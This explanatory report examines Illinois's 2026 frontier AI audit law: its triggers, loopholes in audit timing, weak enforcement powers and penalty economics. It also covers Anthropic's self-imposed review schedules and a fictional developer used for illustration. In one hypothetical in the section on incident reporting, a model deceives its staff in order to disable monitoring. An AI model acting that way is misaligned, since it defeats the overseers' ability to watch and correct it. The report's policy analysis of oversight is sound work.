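# Mandatory Periodic Audits of Frontier AI Developers and How They Are Enforced

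## What a periodic audit duty is and where it can fail

In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines an organization, gathers evidence, and states whether the organization's claims are accurate or whether it has met a given standard. A periodic audit duty is a legal obligation to undergo an audit at regular intervals, usually every year. Listed companies have long had this duty for their accounts. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first such law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

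An audit duty is a legal requirement. In September 2026 the leaders of six American technology companies joined a White House accord that asks for external audits, but CBS News, in *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, described it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge, which a company can drop without breaking the law. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA defended compulsory evaluations, where the risk warrants them, as a check on false claims. It cited a comment that market incentives probably favor lax audits if they have any effect at all. Opponents replied that accepted standards hardly exist and that the costs weigh most on small firms. A legislature that imposes a duty faces another problem, because the company under audit usually hires the auditor, holds the evidence and knows when the audit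 will happen.

### What the auditor examines

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarn, publishes a frontier AI framework, which is a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, Tarn commits to testing every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and to requiring two signatures before anyone copies its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Tarn (the audited party) hires a firm called Pell (the auditor) to examine the framework.

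In a compliance audit, Pell checks whether Tarn ran the tests and collected the signatures. In an adequacy assessment, it judges whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) makes the same distinction, but prefers "review" for checks against standards that a company adopts voluntarily and keeps "audit" for legal obligations. The distinction matters because a company can comply fully with a framework that requires almost nothing. If Tarn had committed only to "consider" testing, it could comply without running any tests. The paper warns that commitments this vague turn the exercise into box-ticking, and cites OpenAI's first safety framework, which called its own risk thresholds speculative.

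Testing a single model is also different from an audit. If an evaluator puts ten thousand questions to Tarn's model in March and finds nothing wrong, that result doesn't show whether an employee stole the weights in May. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization, and they define an audit as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards. A statute that requires only a compliance check is narrower than this definition.

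### The steps of the duty

An audit duty starts with a trigger, the condition that brings a company under the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, uses two triggers, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company near a threshold can keep a training run just below it or move revenue to a sister company, unless the law counts affiliates and later training, as the Illinois text does. Legislators can also tie an audit to an event, such as a model release or a serious incident. This focuses the audit on the risk, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist it because the audit could delay a release.

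An audit requirement of "every year" is ambiguous because it can refer to when the company signs a contract with the auditor, the months the auditor examines, or when the auditor finishes. Tarn might sign with Pell on December 30, agree that Pell will examine January to June even though a risky release came in August, and set no deadline for the report. If the law sets a deadline only for signing the contract, Tarn has complied. Homewood and colleagues point out that companies free to choose the timing may schedule a review only when the indicators look good. A fixed date allows what they call "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules in the weeks when they expect the reviewer. A year is also a long time in this industry. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

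Next the company chooses and pays an auditor. An auditor that depends on a large client has a reason to keep that client happy, and the smaller the auditor, the larger the share of its income at stake. The Illinois text bans paying by result, but this doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to win next year's contract. However, a company that wants outsiders to believe the report will look for a firm with a good reputation to lose. The choice also affects what the auditor is able to notice. When Homewood and colleagues compared candidates in 2025, they rated the big accounting firms high on experience with compliance work and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research the reverse. Tarn could therefore pick a reputable firm that is the least likely to understand its logs.

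Auditors may get access to several layers of evidence. Organization charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself, internal reports show its procedures, interviews and observation show what employees do, and system logs and direct tests show what the models and safeguards do. An auditor who sees only the charts and minutes can easily miss a gap between policy and practice. Tarn could hand over those documents on the first morning and take four months to produce the logs, without ever refusing a request. Its employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Some caution about access is legitimate. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Brundage and colleagues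 want access to be both deep and secure, but a company can use security as a reason to limit depth.

The auditor then writes a report, normally after the company has seen a draft. The company can fairly correct factual errors at this stage, but it can also spend weeks disputing whether a lapse was "material", which matters because under the Illinois text the auditor describes only material deviations. Once the report is finished, the company may have a choice between publishing nothing, a bare statement that an audit took place, a summary, or a detailed but redacted report. The Illinois text requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so any delay in delivering the report also delays publication.

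Correction means repairing what the auditor found. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of responses, from continuing despite the findings to holding back certain releases until the company complies in every area. Without such a consequence, Pell may find the same missing signatures next year. A sanction is the penalty for breach, whether a fine, a court order or the loss of a permission. Before it is imposed, an official has to learn of the breach, decide to act and prove the case, and a company can delay that final step for years. Legislators can remove some of these steps with an automatic consequence, which follows a missed audit without any official choosing to act. For example, Tarn's permission to offer its models lapses on July 1 unless Pell's report has arrived.

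### Two questions about oversight

Most of these openings depend on who controls the timing and who has the power to compel. Control of timing is the audited party's power to decide when an audit starts, what period it covers or when the report is finished, as Tarn did with its December contract. Power to compel is a public body's legal ability to order an audit, obtain the evidence, or stop an activity until the audit is done. A state office lacks that power if it can only write to ask how the audit is going, and Tarn can answer that Pell is still at work.

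Oversight is weak when the developer controls the timing and nobody can readily compel the audit. An official with strong powers can do little about a late report if the law sets no due date, and a due date does little if nobody can act when it is missed. Officials also need staff to use their legal powers. Short, Toffel and colleagues describe regulators with resources "wildly inadequate to the task", who must ask whether they can persuade firms to obey when enforcement is extremely unlikely.

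Weak oversight may well produce thin audit reports rather than missing ones. Formal compliance means that the company filed an audit report, accurate or not. Substantive compliance means that the audit was thorough, the report is accurate, and the company corrected the faults. Counting reports cannot distinguish the two. If Pell reads only the files Tarn picked out for it and certifies Tarn on time, Tarn has complied only formally. If Pell instead draws its own sample of releases and reports that two skipped the weapons test, and Tarn then tests both models and fixes its procedure, Tarn has complied substantively, even though the report is less favorable.

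### When evasion pays

Economists have a simple way of putting the company's choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to an audit duty, and to a company that cares only about expected money, the condition is:

*S* > *p* × *F* + *L*

*S* is what the company saves by evading, *p* is the chance that it pays a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *L* is the expected loss of reputation or permission. The company gains by evading when the left side is larger.

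Suppose a full audit would cost Tarn $3 million in fees, staff time and a postponed release. If the largest possible fine is $1 million and nothing else is at stake, Tarn gains by skipping the audit even when the fine is certain. If the fine is $20 million, the chance of paying it, *p*, is the chance that the authority notices multiplied by the chance that it then acts and wins. If those chances are 90% and 10%, *p* is 9% and the expected fine is $1.8 million, so skipping is still cheaper. That changes if Tarn also expects to lose $2 million of business from customers who wanted to see the report, which brings its expected loss to $3.8 million, or if the fine is automatic once the authority notices, which raises the expected fine to $18 million.

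But Tarn could instead buy a shallow audit. Suppose it costs $0.5 million, $2.5 million less than a thorough one, and the authority has a 5% chance of discovering how shallow it was. Even if discovery always led to a $20 million fine, the expected fine would be only $1 million, so Tarn will buy the shallow audit. A heavy, automatic penalty for a missing report can therefore secure formal compliance without improving substantive compliance, unless somebody also checks the auditors' work.

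For a real developer, *S* includes the cost of the audit itself, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at hundreds of thousands of dollars in its comments to NTIA. Another commenter thought audit costs were modest compared with development costs. A fee of that size is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The larger savings presumably come from avoiding delay and unwelcome findings, and an outsider would find those savings hard to estimate.

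Under the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the penalty, but Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance matters more, and says that no prominent theory explains why. Companies may also comply more than the formula predicts, though economists disagree about how well the evidence supports this. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) started from evidence that people often obey regulations even when inspections are infrequent. In their laboratory experiment, participants moved between two groups, with different chances of inspection and different fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them compliant. Compliance shifted less sharply than the model predicted. Cason and Gangadharan attributed the gap to bounded rationality, meaning that people respond to incentives without calculating the best response exactly. A company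 may therefore comply even when the formula shows that it has no financial reason to.

### Why evidence must come from other industries

No developer has yet undergone an audit under the Illinois law, so part of the evidence on how such duties work has to come from industries with long-established audits, some of which are better comparisons than others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine regimes for high-risk industries, mostly American. They found public bodies more involved where the information is sensitive, where checking a firm's claims is costly, where the risks are uncertain and could fall on third parties, and where a few firms dominate the market. In aviation, officials help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only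 the auditors. By these criteria, frontier AI is closer to aviation. The study did not measure how well any of the regimes works, so it helps in choosing comparisons but cannot settle which design to copy.

To be comparable on enforcement, a regime also needs a recurring audit duty, an audited firm that holds most of the evidence, and a private auditor between the firm and the state. It helps greatly if the rules on timing, payment or compulsion differ between places or changed at some point, because the effects can then be compared. New York City's bias audits of hiring software, the European Union's audits of large online platforms, pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and American inspections of audit firms in China each have several of these features, but none has them all. They resemble frontier AI audits least in measurement. An inspector can check a pollution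 auditor's figure by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but many promises in a frontier AI framework have no figure to check. Evidence about whom auditors try to please should therefore carry over to AI better than evidence about how easily inspectors can detect false audit reports.

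## Illinois: the first law requiring annual audits of AI developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) count Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither earlier law has a comparable audit requirement.

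SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with rules for AI developers, and the General Assembly passed the final version eighteen days later, on May 29. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the House vote was unanimous and the Senate vote nearly unanimous.

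At the signing, Pritzker argued that Congress had been unwilling to act and that without state rules a handful of companies would escape accountability while ordinary people bore the consequences, the Daily Herald reported. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives a reason for requiring an audit. Earlier laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves, and an audit has someone else verify them. OpenAI, which the act covers, endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq. This is weak evidence that the law is strict, because it mainly shows that the company expects to find the law tolerable.

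Opposition centered on the audit requirement, which FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* called contentious among some industry groups. Levi and colleagues see the act as adding to a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the patchwork as less of a problem, because the three states' laws are similar enough to work as a single national standard. That argument does little to address objections to the audit, which is the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two.

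### Which companies must hire an auditor

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company above the thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Under the definition the Illinois General Assembly enacted, a company can qualify once it starts training a large enough model, even if it has nothing to sell yet. Revenue means the combined gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a small AI laboratory inside a large conglomerate can qualify.

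The revenue test also affects when the audit duty begins. A company that has been above both thresholds for some time has the duty from January 1, 2028, while a newcomer has it from 90 days after it qualifies. If Tarn, the fictional developer, first takes in more than $500 million during 2028, it qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its duty begins on April 1.

The law is less clear about a company that further trains a model somebody else developed. The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, contained two sentences about such companies, but the enacted text omits them. A court might have to decide whether the original training run counts toward the second company's computing total. The question will probably come up more often as models grow. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, and that analysts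 project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Fewer companies than that will have to hire an auditor, because one developer can train several models and some developers will fall below the revenue threshold.

### What the audit covers

The auditor checks the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its protection of model weights and its internal use of its models. The developer must comply with the framework and review it every year. Section 10 also requires a report with each new model and periodic summaries of internal risk, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

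Two important duties are in sections the audit does not cover. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. Suppose Tarn discovers that a model deceived its staff to disable monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and never reports it. Tarn has broken Section 15, but Pell, its auditor, has no duty under the act to look for the missing report. Tarn's framework must describe how it responds to incidents, but Tarn can choose whether to include a promise to notify the state. If it does, the failure to report also breaches Section 10 and falls within the audit.

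Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act* describes the audit more broadly, as a check of "substantial compliance with the Act". Section 17 is the one part of the text that supports this reading. It sets the conditions for accepting a federal law in place of the Illinois one, and it refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as if the Illinois audit already covered it. But Section 10 creates the audit duty, and its wording limits the audit to that section.

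The audit therefore mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and does little to assess whether that framework is adequate. An earlier bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required a safety plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required the auditor to point out any passage too unclear to check. SB 315 has neither requirement. Its auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which calls for some judgment of quality, but the developer can still write a framework that promises little.

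Tarn can also change the framework. Suppose Pell finds that Tarn's staff often copied model weights without the two signatures the framework requires. Tarn can delete the rule, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and pass on that point next year. The deletion would be public and wouldn't excuse the earlier breaches, but the act sets no minimum standard that would prevent it.

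### The auditor and the evidence

The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in the United States usually refers to financial auditing standards. Accepted standards for AI barely exist, as opponents of mandatory evaluations told NTIA, so the auditor will have to choose its own criteria. But it must describe its method in the report, so readers can judge the criteria it chose.

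The auditor must also be competent, which includes having "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists, a sensible combination given how Homewood and colleagues rated the two groups. But the requirement concerns the firm's past experience and doesn't expressly make it use specialists on the audit itself. Didech's bill required the auditor to employ or contract such experts "in conducting the audit".

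A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as owning its shares. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract between them would count. It also doesn't limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client. Payment may not depend on the results, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on the audit. No state official approves the auditor, so the developer is the first to judge whether the auditor qualifies.

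These rules could make suitable auditors hard to find. The act creates demand from only a few companies, and each will want a firm that knows frontier models and has no financial tie to it. A firm that builds a specialist team for so few clients will depend heavily on each of them. If the suitable firms are busy, a developer will have a plausible excuse for starting its audit late.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may impose security protocols, such as banning copying, limiting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on site. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments on the auditor's qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns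 from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Protecting proprietary information is legitimate, but an auditor who leaves without copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding, and officials who later doubt the audit will have less to examine. The act doesn't mention interviews or direct tests of models, so Pell would have to argue that these count as "materials".

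### What the public and the state receive

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, identify any "material deviations", explain the reasons for them and make recommendations. It must also name the people who did the work, describe the information they reviewed and carry the lead auditor's signature. The act doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, but a continuing breach of the framework is itself punishable.

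Within the same 30 days, the developer also sends the redacted copy it publishes to the Attorney General and to the emergency management agency, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions, each of which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

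State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may show them a version with the same redactions. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists full reports as going to both offices, but the enacted text doesn't provide for that. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, but this exemption doesn't give officials a right to demand them. The drafters evidently expected officials to hold an unredacted report sometimes, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the state obtained it through a lawsuit.

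Earlier drafts would have given the state more information. The table compares the act with Didech's bill and with the Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11.

| | Didech's bill | First amendment | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| How often | Retain an auditor "at least once every calendar year" | "Annually retain" | "Annually retain" |
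| Conflicts and payment | Auditor must be "reputable" | No rule | No financial interest; no payment by result |
| Faults in the report | Any noncompliance | Any noncompliance identified | Material deviations |
| Publication of the report | Not required | Required, without a deadline | Within 30 days of receipt |
| What officials may see | Unredacted report | Report with only the redactions federal law requires | Report with the developer's redactions |

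The second amendment made most of these changes to SB 315. It improved the auditor's independence and gave the public a publication date, but restricted what officials can see. The narrowing from "noncompliance" to "material deviations" also gives the auditor room to leave out lapses. If Tarn skipped the weapons test for one minor model out of ten, Pell might decide the lapse was not material and omit it, and officials reading a redacted report would be unlikely to notice.

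The next audit provides a check on redactions, though a slow one. The redaction rule is part of Section 10, so the auditor must test compliance with it. If Tarn blacks out half of its 2028 audit report without good reason, the next auditor should treat that as a deviation. However, Tarn may hire Pell again for that audit.

### When the audit has to happen

From January 1, 2028, a large developer "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and doesn't specify which months the audit must cover. The 30-day limit on publication starts only when the report arrives, so it doesn't create a deadline for the audit.

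Suppose Tarn has been above both thresholds since 2027. It waits until December 15, 2028, to sign a contract with Pell. Pell delivers its report on November 30, 2029, and Tarn publishes it on December 30, the last permitted day. The public sees the first audit almost two years after the duty began. If the contract limited the audit to the first half of 2028, the most recent events in the report are eighteen months old at publication. Tarn signs its second contract in December 2029 and continues on the same schedule.

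Tarn's lawyers would argue that it has complied, because "annually" modifies "retain" and Tarn retained an auditor in 2028 and again in 2029. The act sets exact deadlines elsewhere, such as 72 hours for incident reports and 30 days for publication, so a court might infer that legislators chose not to set one for completing the audit.

The Attorney General would first cite the penalty section, which applies to a developer that "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit of compliance". Hiring an auditor isn't the same as having the audit performed, and Pell had barely begun at the end of 2028. Law firms also tend to describe the duty as having an audit done. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* refers to hiring third parties "to annually audit compliance", and Latham & Watkins to an "annual compliance audit". Tarn would reply that the penalty section covers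 only an audit "as required by subsection (d)", which uses the words "annually retain". Even if the act requires one completed audit a year, the year might run from the day Tarn signed the contract, which would make a report in November 2029 on time.

The Attorney General's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If signing a contract were enough, a developer could hire an auditor every year and never receive a report. But a judge could rule that a developer must obtain a report and still find Tarn's schedule lawful. When a statute sets no deadline, courts often require people to comply within a reasonable time, and Tarn could argue that eleven months is reasonable for a new and difficult kind of audit. The state would have a good case against a developer that never produced a report, but a much weaker one against Tarn. No developer can breach the duty before 2028, so the courts are unlikely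 to resolve the question soon.

A due date would settle most of this. The act doesn't expressly authorize any official to set one by rule, so the surest remedy is an amendment. The emergency management agency must send the legislature any recommended changes by January 1, 2029, and every year after. On Tarn's schedule, the first recommendations would come out eleven months before the first audit report.

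Section 10 also gives developers some control over when they must send the agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". Didech's bill set three months as the longest permitted interval. SB 315 adds that the developer must communicate its schedule in writing, with updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the last five words, which are missing from the first amendment, give the agency a veto over the schedule itself or only over later updates. If the veto covers only updates, Tarn could choose to report once a year, and the state would have to prove in court that this was unreasonable. That would be a serious gap, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months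 before releasing it.

### What officials can do about a missing audit

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty if the report never arrives. The agency that receives the reports has no power to fine a developer over an audit, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. It also gives no official an express power to order an audit on a given date, appoint a different auditor, subpoena the auditor's working papers or stop the use of a model until the audit is complete. Every large developer must name a contact person for the state's inquiries, but the act sets no deadline for answering them.

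The Attorney General may have stronger powers under other laws, since Section 30 preserves all existing rights and remedies. State consumer-protection laws commonly allow an attorney general to demand documents from a business and to seek an injunction, a court order to stop a practice, when the business has deceived the public. Such a law would apply more clearly to a developer that advertised an audit it never had than to one whose auditor is merely slow. In a lawsuit under the act itself, the state could seek the unredacted report and the working papers through discovery, but it would have to decide to sue before seeing them.

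Officials may therefore depend on employees to tell them what happened. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation in good faith. An engineer who knew that Tarn had kept its logs from Pell could report it. This protection matters most when an audit is shallow, because officials are unlikely to recognize that from a redacted report. Even then, the audit law's penalties apply only to the developer, so Pell faces no fine under that law for a careless or dishonest report.

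The legislature provided stricter enforcement for a less important duty, filing a disclosure statement. From January 1, 2027, Section 18 prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every year. If the statement is missing, the agency can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day without waiting for the Attorney General to sue.

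A developer therefore needs an up-to-date list of owners and addresses to operate, but not an audit. Tarn could renew its statement in January 2029 while Pell was still reading its first documents. The legislature could have required developers to submit their latest audit report with each renewal. That would have set a yearly due date for the report and made it unlawful to operate without one.

The agency may be able to achieve part of this by itself. Under Section 18, the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency". Officials could try to use those words to require the auditor's name, the date of the contract and the expected date of the report. Tarn might object that the act already lists what the statement must identify. If the agency won that argument, it would learn of delays early, and false answers would cost $1,000 a day. A developer could still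 renew its statement by truthfully answering that the audit was unfinished.

### What a missed audit costs

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums don't rise with the size of the company or the length of the delay. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, they are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, they are 0.002% and 0.006%.

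The act doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that skips the audit probably commits only one violation a year, because the duty to publish doesn't begin until there is a report. On that assumption, ten years without an audit would cost at most $28 million ($1 million for the first year and $3 million for each of the other nine).

In the earlier invented example, a full audit cost Tarn $3 million in fees, staff time and delay, and Tarn had a 9% chance of paying a penalty. Its expected fine for a first missed audit is therefore at most $90,000. Skipping the audit would save money unless Tarn also expected to lose more than $2.91 million in reputation or business. Even a certain fine of $3 million, the maximum for a later violation, would only equal the cost of the audit.

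Concern for reputation may well provide the rest of the incentive to comply. For a company at the revenue threshold, $2.91 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue, and openly refusing an audit could easily cost it more than that if a few large customers left. Because the act requires publication, customers can see on the company's own website that a report is missing. Outright refusal therefore seems unlikely. A late or shallow audit is more tempting, because customers have no due date to compare it with and can't easily see what the auditor left out.

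A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as one that skips the audit, so an honest report can also lead to larger fines than no report. If a thorough audit disclosed three separate breaches, and a court counted them as one first violation and two later ones, Tarn would risk fines of $7 million, compared with $1 million for skipping the audit. The state might learn of the breaches some other way, and the Attorney General might go easier on a company whose own auditor found them. But the act doesn't promise a lower penalty for that, so Tarn has a financial reason to prefer a less thorough auditor or a framework that is harder to breach.

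### Accepting a federal audit instead

Section 17 lets a developer satisfy the act by following federal rules that the emergency management agency has accepted as equivalent. The agency must consult the Attorney General and list the qualifying federal laws, regulations or guidance documents on its website. This differs from preemption, in which Congress overrides state law with or without the state's agreement.

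A federal document qualifies only if its incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require independent outside audits on substantially equivalent or stricter terms, so a voluntary federal pledge presumably wouldn't qualify. The first amendment to SB 315 had no audit condition, but it let a federal rule replace only the incident-reporting section, while the enacted clause covers the whole act, including the audit duty.

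A developer that chooses this route declares its choice to the agency. It then complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard is also a violation in Illinois. If Tarn chose a federal rule with a fixed date for audit reports, it would have a deadline that the Illinois act lacks. But Tarn can revoke its declaration and return to the Illinois rules, so the deadline would apply only while it stayed on this route.

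## Review schedules that AI companies set for themselves

The Illinois audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, but AI developers already set timetables for their own safety reviews. Their record of keeping or missing those timetables is useful evidence of what developers do when they control the timing and no official can compel them. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a fine, because a company that breaks its own promise mainly risks embarrassment and some lost business.

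Anthropic has published dated versions of its safety policy since September 2023, along with notes on what it changed and why. Six companies promised external audits in the White House accord of September 2026 but agreed on dates only later.

### How Anthropic kept its first schedule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. The first version called for evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, every three months. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra days had improved its elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underrate them. It then clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months.

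After missing the deadline by three days, Anthropic changed the rule, cutting the minimum number of rounds of testing from about four a year to two. Its reason has some merit, since a rushed test can make a dangerous model look harmless, but a one-week grace period would have covered the delay. The change allows longer gaps between tests in an industry where, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks.

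The same review disclosed three other shortfalls, at least one of which probably mattered more than the delay. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting these can understate what a model can do, so a round of tests finished on time could still have been too weak. Anthropic had also replaced the tests its policy specified for autonomous work without amending the policy's text, which one reading of the policy required. In one domain, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, because its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence.

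Anthropic responded to the delay, the replaced tests and the missing margin partly by rewording its policy, and to the weak elicitation by starting to track the gaps. Anthropic itself judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and its compliance tracking needed work. It deserves credit for reporting a three-day delay that few outsiders could have noticed, but a record that depends on self-reporting will miss whatever a less candid company leaves out.

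A legal duty might not prevent this kind of change. The Illinois act lets a developer specify its own "reasonable" schedule for summaries of internal risk, so it could try to lengthen the interval from three months to six for the reason Anthropic gave.

Anthropic has also kept promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its policy required a similar analysis only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, though it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. It published the report anyway on February 10, 2026. This is better evidence of good faith than meeting a requirement would have been, although the promise applied only when Anthropic released a new model, and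 Anthropic would itself decide which models were "clearly" more capable.

In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two goals from the public list of safety plans it had introduced in its policy 37 days earlier. One was to produce an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The other was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Starting the projects was enough to meet the second goal, and the company then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the work itself.

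### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic replaced most of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The previous version had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. The company now separates the plans it expects to carry out by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

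Anthropic still promises to delay development, but the promise is narrower. It applies, for example, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

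Anthropic made this change in anticipation of a careful developer pausing and careless ones overtaking it, a situation that the policy says "has not yet arisen". The change to the testing interval, by contrast, followed a miss. But the effect is similar for anyone who relied on the old promise, because Anthropic withdrew it before circumstances required the company to keep it. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite reported pushing for it for about a year. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the old policy bound the company to pause, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

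The new policy has two recurring documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the public list of goals mentioned above. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that falling short of them would "reflect poorly" on it. The company also promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

The other document, the Risk Report, has a firmer timetable. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that it uses internally. Each report must be current as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic has published the first report under this system.

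Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, adopted Anthropic's rule. It publishes a report on March 1 covering its models as of January 30, and the next report on September 1. A model released on January 31 might not appear in a Risk Report for seven months. If Tarn judged that model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it would have to publish a separate analysis at release. Under the Illinois act, Tarn could arguably take almost two years to publish its first audit. Anthropic's rule is tighter because it limits the time between publications, whereas the one-year limit in the Illinois wording applies to hiring the auditor. Anyone can check the time between Risk Reports by comparing their dates.

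It is harder to hold the company to the contents of its reports. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep its later practice consistent with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If Tarn's report described a rule that two people must sign before anyone copies model weights, Tarn could suspend the rule in April and disclose this in September without breaking the promise. Tarn would still have to make what the policy calls a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

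Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can propose changes to it, including to the reporting interval. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, but does not need the consent of the trust or of anyone outside the company. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public might get no advance warning that a report due next week is now due in three months.

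Anthropic revised the new policy four times between February and July 2026, which shows how easily it can change the policy. At least one revision added a check on the company. Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer.

### When an outsider has to look

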